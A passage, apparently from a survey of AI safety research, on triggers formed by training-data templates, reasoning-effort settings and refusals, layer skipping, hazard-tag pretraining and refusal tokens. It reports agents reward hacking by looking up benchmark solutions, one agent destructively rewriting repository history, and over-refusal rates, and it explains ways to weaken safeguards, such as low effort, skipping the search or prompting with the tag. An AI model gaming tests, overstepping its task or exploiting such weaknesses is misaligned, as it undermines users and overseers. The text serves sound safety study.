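The type of task can also act as a label. Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which safety training on chat prompts removed misalignment in chat tests but left up to 70% of it in some tests with agents. Outside testers who don't know the training data are at a further disadvantage, because they are unlikely to think of asking for a Python string or mentioning fish.

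Checking parts of the training data separately can miss a trigger. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the trigger appeared only after the suspicious examples were mixed with other data, so a developer who trained a trial model on those examples alone would have found little wrong. If one source of data contains bad examples and has its own template, that template can become the trigger even though nobody chose it as a label. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such marks before combining data from different sources, but they have not yet tested this.

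## Reasoning effort settings in current models

Few users see the labels used in the experiments so far, but many can choose a model's reasoning effort. Current models often write out their reasoning before they reply, and a setting such as "low" or "high" controls how much they write. Developers offer the higher levels for difficult tasks, so choosing one is the closest that ordinary users come to asking directly for better output. Higher effort made gpt-oss much safer when harmful requests were well hidden, but in other tests it made no difference or caused more accidents.

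### What the levels mean

In gpt-oss, the setting is a line in the system message, such as "Reasoning: high". The default is medium, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* presents the levels as a trade-off between speed and performance. Users of hosted models pick a level through an API option or in a coding tool, much as SteerLM's users set a score.

Default effort settings differ between models, and the same setting name can mean different things. *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists the default as "low" for GPT-5.6 Sol, "medium" for GPT-6 Astra and "high" for Claude Fable 5.1. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with company data, notes that Kimi K3 treats "medium" as "high", and that GLM 5.3 Flash treats both "low" and "medium" as "high". Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, has a continuous scale, which *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models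 Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) used at 0.70 and 0.99. A safety result for "high" effort in one model is therefore weak evidence about "high" effort in another.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the training only briefly. OpenAI trained the models to support three levels, and a higher level makes the reasoning longer on average. The passage gives no details of the rewards or the training data. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, collected what other developers have published about their methods:

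- Qwen3 has a thinking budget, and the software interrupts the reasoning when the budget runs out.
- DeepSeek-V4 learned from several specialist models, which its developers had trained with different penalties for length.
- Kimi K3 lost reward in training when it exceeded a token budget for the problem.
- Inkling received an effort value during reinforcement learning and paid a cost for each token.

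Sun and colleagues add that developers sometimes disclose their methods only in part. The published methods mostly control length, and they do not guarantee that a higher effort level improves performance on any particular task.

### More reasoning instead of a higher score

A quality token stands for a score, so its effect depends on what the scorer liked. An effort setting stands for an amount of reasoning. Write x for the prompt, e for the effort level, r for the reasoning and y for the reply. The probability of a reply is then

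p(y | x, e) = Σ p(r | x, e) × p(y | x, r, e)

where the sum runs over every piece of reasoning the model might write. The setting mainly affects the first factor, by making longer reasoning more likely. Whether this leads to more refusals depends on what the extra reasoning contains. It might uncover a danger that the model would otherwise miss, or it might produce an argument for complying.

A hypothetical example shows how a low effort setting could weaken safety without anyone intending it. Suppose that training subtracts a penalty from the reward for each token, and that checking a request for hidden harm takes 200 tokens. Before the penalty, the check raises the average reward by 0.02, because it occasionally prevents a dangerous answer that would score badly. At high effort, the penalty is 0.00001 per token, or 0.002 for the check, so checking still raises the net reward. At low effort,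 the penalty is 0.0002 per token, or 0.04 for the check, so the model learns to skip it. If the score doesn't reflect safety, the check lowers the net reward at every effort level.

One reason to expect reasoning effort to affect safety behaviour in gpt-oss is that OpenAI taught these models to refuse through deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about safety rules before it answers. A low setting shortens the reasoning on which those refusals depend.

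Raising the reasoning effort can improve a model's answers in one area without improving them in another. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high. On HealthBench Consensus, a set of health conversations that several doctors had validated, it scored 90.6%, 90.8% and 89.9% at the same settings.

Longer reasoning also gives operators more text to keep private. OpenAI warns that the reasoning in gpt-oss doesn't meet the same safety standards as the final reply and may contain harmful content. An operator who shows the reasoning to users could expose them to dangerous details even when the model then refuses the request.

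### Harmful requests scattered through a long text

The clearest evidence that effort affects refusals comes from *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026), which split each of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, into two, three or four fragments. No fragment stated the whole request. For instance, one might mention only an action and another only its target. In the hardest version, the model also had to work out a missing idea that connected the fragments.

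Fu and colleagues either placed the fragments at random points in text from old books, up to a total of 64,000 tokens, or used them with no added text. The final question neutrally asked the model to combine the information. To refuse, the model had to detect that the combined request was harmful.

The table shows the share of safe replies, averaged over the three ways of splitting the requests.

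| Model and length of text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, no added text | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-120b, across lengths | 27.0% | 64.6% | 80.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, 16,000 tokens | 7% | 60% | 76% |

The low-effort figure of 27.0% can't be a simple average over the main test's three lengths (0, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens). That average would be 28% even if the model had given no safe replies at 16,000 tokens. The figure must cover other lengths or weight the three unequally, but the trend is the same in every row.

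These percentages understate how often the model gave harmful help. Another model rated each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning the reply fully served the harmful aim, counted as unsafe. Partial help counted as safe, as did failed attempts to put the fragments together. Poor puzzle-solving therefore can't make low effort look less safe. The smaller gpt-oss model also solved 95 to 100% of harmless puzzles of the same kind.

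When a single fragment contained the whole request, gpt-oss-120b replied safely 98 to 100% of the time with its standard settings. A test of only such requests would leave almost no room for reasoning effort to make a difference.

### Noticing harm and refusing

Fu and colleagues suggest that at low effort the model uses up its limited reasoning on combining the fragments and has little left for judging the result. At low effort, the model did worst on the version with the missing idea, and extra effort helped more with the harder versions. They also found that gpt-oss-20b's reasoning averaged 311 characters at low effort, and that in 72.7% of cases the model combined the fragments without recognising the request as harmful. At high effort the reasoning averaged 3,884 characters, and this happened in 13.0% of cases.

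But their figures suggest that recognition is only part of the explanation. At low effort, the model replied safely in 7% of cases, and in another 20.3% it gave a warning but complied anyway. If all the safe replies came from noticing the harm, the model noticed it in 27.3% of cases and still complied in about three quarters of those. On the same assumption, at high effort it complied in only about an eighth of the cases where it noticed the harm. More reasoning may therefore also help the model act on a danger it has noticed. The researchers caution that this kind of analysis can't establish the cause.

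A smaller result on social bias is consistent with this. *BiasTrace* (2026) found that gpt-oss-120b gave fewer biased answers at medium effort than at low, and that it acknowledged possible bias in its reasoning in 7.1% of cases at medium and 1.5% at low. The reasoning was very short at both levels, averaging 86 tokens at medium and 24 at low. In Qwen3, which reasons at much greater length, overthinking was the strongest predictor of a biased answer, so more reasoning does not always reduce bias.

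Extra reasoning effort offers little protection against people who can choose the level. Someone who sends harmful fragments through an API may be able to request low effort in the same call, and anyone who runs gpt-oss on their own machine can always do so. Extra effort helps more when an attacker hides the fragments in documents that an honest user then gives to the model. But that user may choose low effort to save money on tokens. An operator could set a minimum level for such work.

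*Strong but Brittle* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that raising the effort level of gpt-oss did not strengthen its safeguards against some deliberate attacks.

Further safety training is an alternative, but it can make models refuse harmless requests. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the same fragments. The better one gave safe replies 82.3% of the time, compared with 34.2% for the original model. But it also refused 41.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which resemble harmful ones, while the original refused 1.6%.

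### When reasoning takes too long

Slow reasoning can be dangerous for a robot in a busy street, while in a conversation it is usually just an inconvenience. Xu and colleagues tested this in a simulated city with pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights. An agent receives images of its surroundings, reasons, and picks an action such as moving two metres or waiting. The simulation keeps running while the agent reasons, so a pedestrian can walk into the agent before it has chosen an action.

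The study ran eight models on 36 routes at three levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the average number of collisions per run at the lowest, middle and highest level tested.

| Model | All collisions | Collisions while acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.0 / 29.8 / 51.8 | 3.3 / 8.0 / 17.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.8 / 28.2 / 31.5 | 7.5 / 3.6 / 2.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.3 / 18.9 / 64.9 | 6.0 / 5.4 / 4.2 |
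| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.2 / 20.9 / 46.6 | 24.3 / 8.9 / 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.6 / 33.0 / 81.2 | 2.7 / 5.5 / 8.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision | 55.2 / 71.0 / 80.5 | 4.5 / 7.6 / 5.6 |
| Inkling | 29.8 / 36.6 / 49.4 | 12.4 / 2.4 / 5.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 37.8 / 78.4 / 90.1 | 9.7 / 5.8 / 2.2 |

Collisions rose with every increase in effort in five of the eight models, while the other three did best at the middle level. Going from the provider's default to the highest level raised the average from 40.7 to 62.0, almost entirely because of collisions that happened while the agent was still reasoning. Claude Fable 5.1's time per decision, for example, rose from 5.8 seconds to 51.9. The agents reached their destination about equally often, in 94.1% of runs at the default and 94.8% at the highest level, so measuring only task success would not have revealed the increase in collisions.

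Collisions that happen while the agent is acting are a better measure of the quality of its decisions. They fell with every increase in effort in four models, most clearly in Claude Sonnet 5, but rose with every increase in GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even these figures partly reflect delay, because a slower agent acts on an older image. Small differences are also unreliable. When Xu and colleagues repeated eight routes with three different arrangements of people and traffic, DeepSeek's total varied by about 19 collisions around an average of 55.

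All the tasks were harmless, so the experiment says nothing about refusals.

### Shortcuts and retries

Effort can also change how an agent gets its results. Sun and colleagues tested agents on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. The original version includes each project's history, which can contain the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read that solution in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. The researchers then removed the history and restricted internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol still tried to look up answers online in 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra-high, but was blocked. Its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

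Looking up an existing fix is a mild form of reward hacking in a test of problem-solving, although it is often good practice for a programmer. Part of this agent's extra effort went into searching more persistently for shortcuts.

More effort doesn't ensure more careful work, either. GLM-5.2 passed a code repository cleanup task at a lower effort level. At its maximum level, it did more checking but rewrote the repository's history and removed a part it should have preserved.

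Success rates usually rise with effort, but not at every step. In *Argo-Bench*, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3 at low effort, 45.1 at medium, 47.6 at high and 51.8 at extra-high, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 18.3, 26.9 and 26.2 on its three levels. On 89 command-line tasks, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra-high, where it solved five more tasks but failed eight it had solved at high. They ran each task only once per level. When they repeated runs on another benchmark, tasks switched from success to failure about as often as chance would predict, so many of the losses are probably noise.

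Because high effort is expensive, Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest level and retrying at the highest only if the answer fails an external check. In their tests on mathematics, science and programming, this method solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest level, usually at a lower cost. They didn't test it on harmful requests, where it could let more harmful answers through. If the model complies at low effort and the answer passes the check, the software never tries the higher level, at which the model might have refused. If the model refuses at low effort, the software treats the refusal as a failure and asks again at the highest level.

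In Fu and colleagues' results, gpt-oss-120b with 64,000 tokens of text fully served the harmful aim 88% of the time at low effort and 37% at high effort. If the check tested only whether an answer did what the request asked, the rate with retries would be roughly 88% or higher. A separate safety check before the first answer is returned would avoid this.

### Skipping layers

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and some systems save computation by skipping layers for tokens that seem to need less processing. This adaptive computation differs from the effort settings above, which change how many tokens the model writes, but it is a useful test of whether developers can cut computation without affecting safety.

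Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, compared Llama 3 8B with FlexiDepth and DiffSkip, two systems that skip some of its computation. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the original model gave harmful replies 8.3% of the time, compared with 41.7% for FlexiDepth and 31.3% for DiffSkip. Both systems also refused 12.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 4.4% for the original, so skipping computation made the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

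When Li and Harris restored FlexiDepth's skipped layers only while it read the prompt, harmful replies fell from 41.7% to 9.6%. Restoring them only while it wrote the answer lowered the rate only to 36.4%. In another test, where FlexiDepth initially gave harmful replies to half the prompts, restoring either layer 18 or layer 20 during reading cut the rate to 21.9%, while restoring layer 32 made no difference.

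Li and Harris also found that detecting harm and refusing are partly separate. A simple classifier could identify harmful requests fairly reliably from the model's internal state at layer 16, halfway through the model. Yet in six cases, skipping a single later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer, though another 170 refusals remained refusals after such a change. The low-effort gpt-oss model, which often warned of a danger and then complied, may have a similar weakness.

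Two other systems in the comparison adjust the amount of reasoning to the question, which is closer to an effort setting. On StrongREJECT, the share of harmful replies rose from 1.6% to 21.3% with Plan-and-Budget and from 38.7% to 89.8% with ARM. These comparisons are between complete systems, so they don't show how much of the increase came from the amount of reasoning.

The paper's own method, SafeDepth, uses safety feedback to learn which layers to skip for each token. It reduced harmful replies on WildJailbreak to 30.2% and refusals of harmless XSTest prompts to 4.0%. These results are better than those of the other two layer-skipping systems, but the rate of harmful replies is still more than three times the original model's. The original model also needed about a quarter less computation in total on these prompts, because its replies were half as long.

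## Marking harmful text in pretraining and steering away from it

The low-effort gpt-oss model sometimes warned that a request was harmful and then complied anyway. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict a hazard token wherever text looks harmful, so that the serving software could act on the model's recognition of harm. The decoder, the part of that software that chooses each next token, avoids text that makes the hazard token likely.

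They trained their 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens of text, about 180 times as much as Korbak and colleagues used to train models with "good" and "bad" control tokens.

### How the scorer rates the raw data

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, first rated a sample of web passages from 0 (safe) to 5 and gave a short reason for each rating. Mild profanity gets a 1, a brief mention of politics or religion can get a 2, stereotypes get a 3, and extremist beliefs get a 4. Threats and instructions for crimes get a 5.

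Two cheaper scorers then rated the rest of the data: Qwen 2.5-7B, which got the same instructions as GPT-4o-mini, and a small classifier trained on GPT-4o-mini's ratings. Each passage received the higher of the two scores, because the researchers cared more about catching harmful text than about avoiding false alarms.

They used the scores in several ways:

- Filtering. Passages with a score of 0 stayed as they were.
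- Rewriting. Llama 3.1 8B turned passages with scores of 1 to 3 into lessons. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
- Refusals. Passages with a 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one person makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why.
- Moral education. The researchers also turned these dialogues into educational articles.
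- Tags. In unsafe passages, they inserted the hazard token before each word after the first with a probability of 5%, or about once every 20 words. They never inserted it in safe passages.

### Predicting a label instead of requesting one

Korbak and colleagues' "good" token comes before the text, and the model writes something to match. The hazard tag appears at random points inside a passage, so the model has to predict it from the words so far. If the model has learned its training data perfectly, then

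p(tag comes next | text so far) = 0.05 × p(passage is unsafe | text so far)

A tag probability of 4% therefore means an 80% chance that the scorer would have called the passage unsafe. The software could use this as the kind of warning Dearnaley proposed.

The estimate is less reliable in long replies. Only 0.6% of unsafe passages would go 100 words without a tag, so a lack of tags is evidence of safety. Suppose a passage has an 80% chance of being unsafe based on its wording alone. After 50 words without a tag, the model should lower this to 24%, and after 100 words to 2%. An alarm with a fixed threshold could therefore miss harm late in a reply. Comparing possible continuations of the same length largely avoids this problem, because the missing tags count equally for all of them.

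### Safe Beam Search

Ordinary beam search keeps several partial replies, called beams, and extends the most probable ones. Maini and colleagues' version, Safe Beam Search, adds a check for the tag:

1. Start with the prompt as the only beam.
2. For each beam, list the N most probable next tokens and append each one to make a candidate.
3. Calculate each candidate's total probability, and look one token ahead to find the probability that the hazard tag comes next.
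4. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
5. Keep the k most probable of the remaining candidates as the new beams.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the text is complete, then return the most probable beam.

In a hypothetical example with one beam and two candidates, the text so far is "My neighbour plays loud music at night, so I will".

| Next word | Probability of the word | Probability that the tag follows | Implied chance that the passage is unsafe |
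|---|---|---|---|
| threaten | 30% | 4.0% | 80% |
| ask | 20% | 0.2% | 4% |

Ordinary beam search would choose "threaten" because it is more probable. Safe Beam Search discards it and continues with "ask".

The rule is relative, so the search always discards half the candidates and keeps the other half. If the tag probabilities were 4.5% and 4.0%, it would continue with a word almost as likely to lead to harm as the one it discarded. If they were 0.02% and 0.01%, it might reject the better word even though neither is likely to lead to harm. It also can't produce a refusal unless the model already ranks the beginning of one among its likely next words. The refusal dialogues in the training data probably make that more likely.

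### Attack success before and after harmless fine-tuning

The researchers measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test prompts that draw a harmful answer. They measured it after pretraining, then after instruction tuning that included refusal training, and then after further training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Method | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After maths training |
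|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Filtering, rewriting, refusals and moral education | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| The same with tags and Safe Beam Search | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

After instruction tuning, all three models looked safe. Training on the maths problems, which contained nothing harmful, undid most of the standard model's refusal training. An operator who adapts a model to a new task could easily weaken its refusals in the same way by accident.

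The researchers also added the measures one at a time and tested each model after the maths training.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% |
| Only passages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten passages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 23.0% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it, which fits the earlier finding that toxic training data makes toxicity easier to suppress. Rewriting and refusals each lowered the rate by more than moral education did, although the paper credits moral education with the largest gain. In one place it gives the final rate as 20.0% instead of 23.0%, but the comparison holds with either figure.

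Tags and search together reduced the rate from 23.0% to 8.3%, but the paper doesn't separate their effects. The 23.0% model appears to have had no tags, and the researchers give no figure for a model with tags and ordinary decoding.

The changes to the data had little effect on general ability. The model trained with every change except tags averaged 42.9% on nine standard tests, compared with 42.8% for the model trained on raw data. The researchers did not publish these scores for the model with tags.

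### The rate, placement and timing of tags

Maini and colleagues tried inserting tags at 3%, 5% and 10% of positions. They report that 5% gave the lowest attack success rate, but don't give the success rates. They also mention testing different placements, but published no results from those tests.

They also compared a model that had tags in pretraining with one that had them only in instruction tuning. After the maths training, the attack success rate was about 8% for the first model and about 30% for the second. They conclude that tags need to be part of pretraining. However, the second model had standard pretraining, without the rewritten passages or refusals, and those measures alone had brought the rate down to 23.0%. The comparison therefore exaggerates the advantage of early tags.

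Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied timing more directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten passages, refusals and tags at the beginning, after 20% of training or after 60%. Until then, the models trained only on safe data. A fourth model, listed as 100%, trained only on safe data throughout.

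For ordinary decoding, they sampled each token from the ten most probable and averaged the results over five random seeds. Safe Beam Search used ten beams. They also attacked the models with GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that makes the model begin its reply with "Sure" when added to a harmful request. The table shows which starting points gave the lowest attack success rates.

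| Test | Ordinary sampling | Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After maths training | about 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The best starting point depends on the decoder, although Sam and colleagues summarise their results as a general advantage for early measures. An operator who always uses the search would want tags from the beginning, unless GCG attacks are the main concern. One who uses ordinary sampling would do better with a model that first learned from safe text. After instruction tuning, all the models resisted direct requests well, with attack success rates of at most about 6%.

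They also trained a simple classifier to tell safe from unsafe text using the model's final-layer activations. It worked best when tags were present from the start, which may explain why the search also worked best then. But the differences were small, with all the models scoring between about 0.78 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The five seeds varied the random choice of words in the replies, not the pretraining, so small differences between starting points could be due to chance. Repeating the pretraining would take a lot of compute, since each run used 32 high-end processors for about a week. The effect of timing is also hard to separate from the effect of quantity, because if tags first appear 60% of the way through training, the model has only the remaining 40% in which to learn them.

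With ordinary sampling, earlier measures made the models slightly more willing to answer harmless requests. With the search, they made the models refuse slightly more often, though the answers the models did give were more helpful. Sam and colleagues also tested a stricter option that stops the reply as soon as the model writes the tag. An operator could then show a standard refusal.

### When the scorer is wrong

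Maini and colleagues checked their scorer against GPT-4o-mini's ratings of about 3,000 other passages. The scorer gave at least 1 to about 95% of the passages that GPT-4o-mini rated 1 or higher. For passages rated 3 or higher, the paper reports a detection rate of 75%, but its detailed counts give 87%. Existing tools caught far fewer of the passages rated 1 or higher, with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, at 10% and a profanity checker at 3%.

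The tradeoff was many false alarms. The scorer flagged 671 of the 2,548 passages (26%) that GPT-4o-mini had rated completely safe. Since most web text is safe, these made up about 61% of everything it flagged. The researchers don't specify the minimum score for a tag. If it was 3, about 29% of the tagged passages would be completely safe by GPT-4o-mini's rating.

False alarms do less damage with tags than with a filter, which would discard the text. If they are random, they also do less damage than one would expect from the figures. The tag probability for a given kind of text should be about 5% times the share of that text the scorer flags. With detection at 95% and false alarms at 26%, that gives 4.75% for unsafe text and 1.3% for safe text, so the search would still usually select the safe candidate.

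Consistent errors are more dangerous. If a scorer always flagged articles about sunlight, for example, the search would avoid harmless advice about sunburn. While the researchers were choosing a scorer, Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure, and a small Qwen model gave a 3 to Christmas worksheets for young children, citing illegal activity. The researchers used neither model as the final scorer, but the ones they chose may make similar errors.

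Conversely, if the scorer always missed some kind of harm, such text would never carry a tag in training. The search would then treat it as safe, and could even rank it above harmless text on a topic that the scorer often flags by mistake. The scorer may miss harmful technical instructions written in a calm tone, since much of the rating scale concerns offensive language and sensitive themes. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks probably require additional work.

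A model can also learn something harmful from text that the scorer correctly labels safe. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an invented world of drugs and their effects. They treated a statement that a drug causes heart failure as a harmless warning, but treated naming a drug as harmful when the user had asked how to cause heart failure. They removed all the harmful text from pretraining and taught the model to refuse such requests.

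With the harmful text removed, the model could still work out the harmful answers from the warnings. Attacks succeeded 30.6% of the time when the attacker wrote the first word of the reply, and 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. Rewriting the harmful text instead of removing it raised these rates to 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing the warnings as well brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. The models were very small and none used hazard tags, but the result suggests that no scorer can find every source of harm by judging passages one at a time.

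### Leaving out the search

Whoever runs the model controls the search, so users of a hosted service can't switch it off unless the operator offers the option. But the operator has a financial reason not to run the search at all, because with ten beams and, for example, ten candidates for each, the software has to check 100 continuations for every token of the reply.

Much of the protection disappears without the search. After the maths training, 23.0% of attacks succeeded against the model with only the data changes, almost three times the rate with tags and search but still well below the 38.8% for standard pretraining. The protection from the data changes works with any decoder because it is in the model's parameters.

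Anyone who downloads a model with tags can skip the search or reverse it by keeping the candidates with the highest tag probabilities. They could also put the tag in the prompt. The tag appeared only in training passages that the scorer rated unsafe, so by Bayes' rule, prompting with it should make harmful text more likely. Neither Maini and colleagues nor Sam and colleagues report testing this.

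The released models, named SafeLM, may not carry this risk. The download pages for locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, the assistant version, and *safelm 1.7b*, the version without instruction tuning, mention rewriting and refusal training but no tags. If these models were trained without tags, people who download them get the protection associated with the 23.0% figure and can't add the search, because the models have no hazard tag to predict.

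In Li and colleagues' own method, a classifier adds the label "Safe" or "Unsafe" after every stretch of up to about 100 words in the training data. An end-of-text marker follows each "Unsafe", so the model learns to check its own writing and stop if it is unsafe. The method needs no special search. In the invented world of drugs, it cut the two attack rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75.0% accuracy on harmless questions.

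They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on ordinary web text with these verdicts. It resisted GCG, and attacks that supply the start of the reply, better than SafeLM did. The comparison is loose, because the two models had different training data and the test doesn't appear to have used Safe Beam Search. The verdicts work only if the software lets the model write them and acts on the marker to stop. Li and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who can send prompts and fine-tune the model through an API, but doesn't have its parameters.

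## Refusal tokens that set how often a model declines

Li and colleagues' verdicts stop a harmful reply after the model has started writing it. With a refusal token, the decision comes at the very start, because the model signals that it will refuse by producing this token first. The operator can read the token's probability before any other word appears and choose how high it must be for the model to decline. The same model can therefore be set to decline more often in one product than in another.

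### Putting the decision into one token

Researchers introduced refusal tokens in December 2024. During fine-tuning, they put a "refuse" token before every reply that declined a request and a "respond" token before every other reply. The model learns to predict one of the two tokens and then write the kind of reply that followed it in training. Software can override the model's choice of token but doesn't have to supply one, whereas Korbak and colleagues' software had to supply the "good" token.

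Some direct evidence indicates that models settle early whether to refuse, as expected from Bayes' rule. In several families of open reasoning models, a classifier used only the model's internal state at the first token, before any visible reasoning, to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Its accuracy was about 88%, with refusals and answers weighted equally.

To get a different refusal rate, developers usually train another model with a different share of refusals in its data. With a refusal token, they can train once, test many thresholds on a set of prompts and keep the one that works best. The token also improved the balance between correct and false refusals when the researchers did not adjust the threshold.

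### The threshold rule

Write p for the probability of the refuse token at the start of the reply and t for the operator's threshold. The software applies a simple rule:

refuse if p > t, otherwise respond

Suppose a model assigns the refuse token a probability of 0.3 for a given prompt. The model answers if the threshold is 0.5 and refuses if it is 0.2. A fixed threshold gives the same decision each time the prompt is repeated. If the token were instead sampled according to its probability, the model would refuse in 30% of attempts, and a user could repeat the prompt until it answered.

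The next table uses invented figures for a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. F1, a common summary score, equals 2C / (2C + F + M), where C is the number of correct refusals, F is the number of false refusals and M is the number of harmful prompts the model answered.

| Threshold | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 6 | 0.89 |
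| 0.2 | 95 | 20 | 0.88 |

Changing the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error at once, because it doesn't change how the model ranks prompts. A change that makes the model refuse fewer harmless prompts also makes it answer any harmful prompts with similar probabilities. Improving the ranking requires better training or another source of information about the prompt.

The F1 scores at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.2 are nearly the same in this example, but the difference between the thresholds might matter a great deal to an operator. If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 would stop 100 more harmful requests and turn away about 140,000 more harmless ones. Fewer harmless requests would probably be refused in real traffic, since safety tests deliberately use harmless prompts that look harmful.

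Jailbreaks make a lenient setting riskier than it appears from such a table. A disguised request presumably gets a lower refusal probability than a plain one, so it is among the first harmful requests the model answers when the operator raises the threshold. The same pattern appeared in work on a related technique, which reduces over-refusal by adjusting the model's internal activations. The adjusted models kept their general abilities and often still refused plain harmful requests, but they became substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

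### A token for each kind of refusal

A second version of the method replaces the single refuse token with one token per category. The categories come from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model shouldn't simply fulfil:

- incomplete requests, which leave out something the model needs
- indeterminate requests, which have no definite answer
- unsupported requests, which need abilities the model lacks
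- humanizing requests, which treat the model as a person with a body or a life
- safety requests, which involve harmful content

Only the last category is about danger. An operator can give each token its own threshold, for example 0.2 for safety, where a missed refusal is more harmful, and 0.7 for incomplete requests, where the model can guess what the user meant.

With separate thresholds for each category, a model can answer a request that it would have refused under a single threshold. Suppose a vaguely worded dangerous request gives the safety token a probability of 0.18 and the incomplete token 0.45, and neither reaches its threshold. The model answers, although the total probability of refusing is 0.63 and a single refusal token with a threshold of 0.5 would have led to a refusal. Comparing the sum of all the refusal probabilities with an additional threshold would fix this, but would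 make the categories somewhat less independent.

### Why the training data needs near misses

The refusal-token researchers also trained on harmless requests that resemble the ones a model should decline. A word such as "kill" then appears in some requests followed by one token and some followed by the other, so the model has to use the rest of the sentence to choose between them.

*Refuse without Refusal* splits refusals in the training data into a stock sentence, such as an apology for not being able to help, and an explanation of why the request is a problem. Training on the stock sentence caused many of the false refusals, because models learned to react to cues such as "shoot" or "blow up". Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals and left safety about the same. A refusal token is even more uniform than a stock sentence, so it might also teach models to react to such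 cues, though the experiment did not test tokens.

### Directions inside the model

The category tokens also changed how the model represents refusals internally. In *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied a public version of Llama 3 8B with a token for each category. As the model processes text, each layer adds to a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The researchers found that different categories of refusal shift these numbers in separable directions. They turned these directions into steering vectors and added them to the residual stream to make refusals more or less likely.

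Their first method, categorical steering, steers the model towards refusal if a simple classifier labels the prompt harmful, and away from refusal otherwise. Their second method, the low-rank combination, blends the category directions into one learned adjustment, U(Vᵀz), where z is the model's current internal state and U and V are narrow matrices. Because the adjustment depends on z, this method can also steer different prompts in different directions.

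The benchmark site Wizwand lists the results on a separate page for each test, including *Over-refusal Evaluation on CoCoNot Contrast* (2026). All figures are percentages of prompts refused.

| Test | Token model alone | Categorical steering | Low-rank combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot, requests to decline | 94.0 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| XSTest, unsafe | 94.5 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| WildGuard, harmful | 59.0 | 77.2 | 73.9 |
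| WildJailbreak, disguised and harmful | 20.5 | 44.6 | 49.1 |
| CoCoNot, harmless near misses | 11.9 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| WildGuard, harmless | 9.5 | 1.1 | 3.8 |

Both kinds of error fell, which moving a threshold can't achieve. The likely reason is that the classifier also assesses each prompt.

The worrying result is on WildJailbreak, where the token model refused about a fifth of the disguised harmful requests, while Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's own assistant version, refused 77.4%. Even with steering, the token model answered about half. It declined 94.0% of CoCoNot's requests, compared with 26.5% for Meta's version, but most of CoCoNot's categories are unrelated to danger. An operator who saw only the CoCoNot scores could easily conclude that the token model could safely be made more lenient.

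The researchers also applied the low-rank adjustment to Llama 3 8B Instruct without further training. Refusals of harmless WildGuard prompts fell from 11.2% to 5.1%, while refusals of disguised harmful requests rose from 77.4% to 78.8%. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that a responsible model should decline, Wizwand lists a drop in refusals from 54.9% to 50.5%. So on a new model, the adjustment can still reduce needless refusals while making the model answer more questions it should decline.

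### One knob or several

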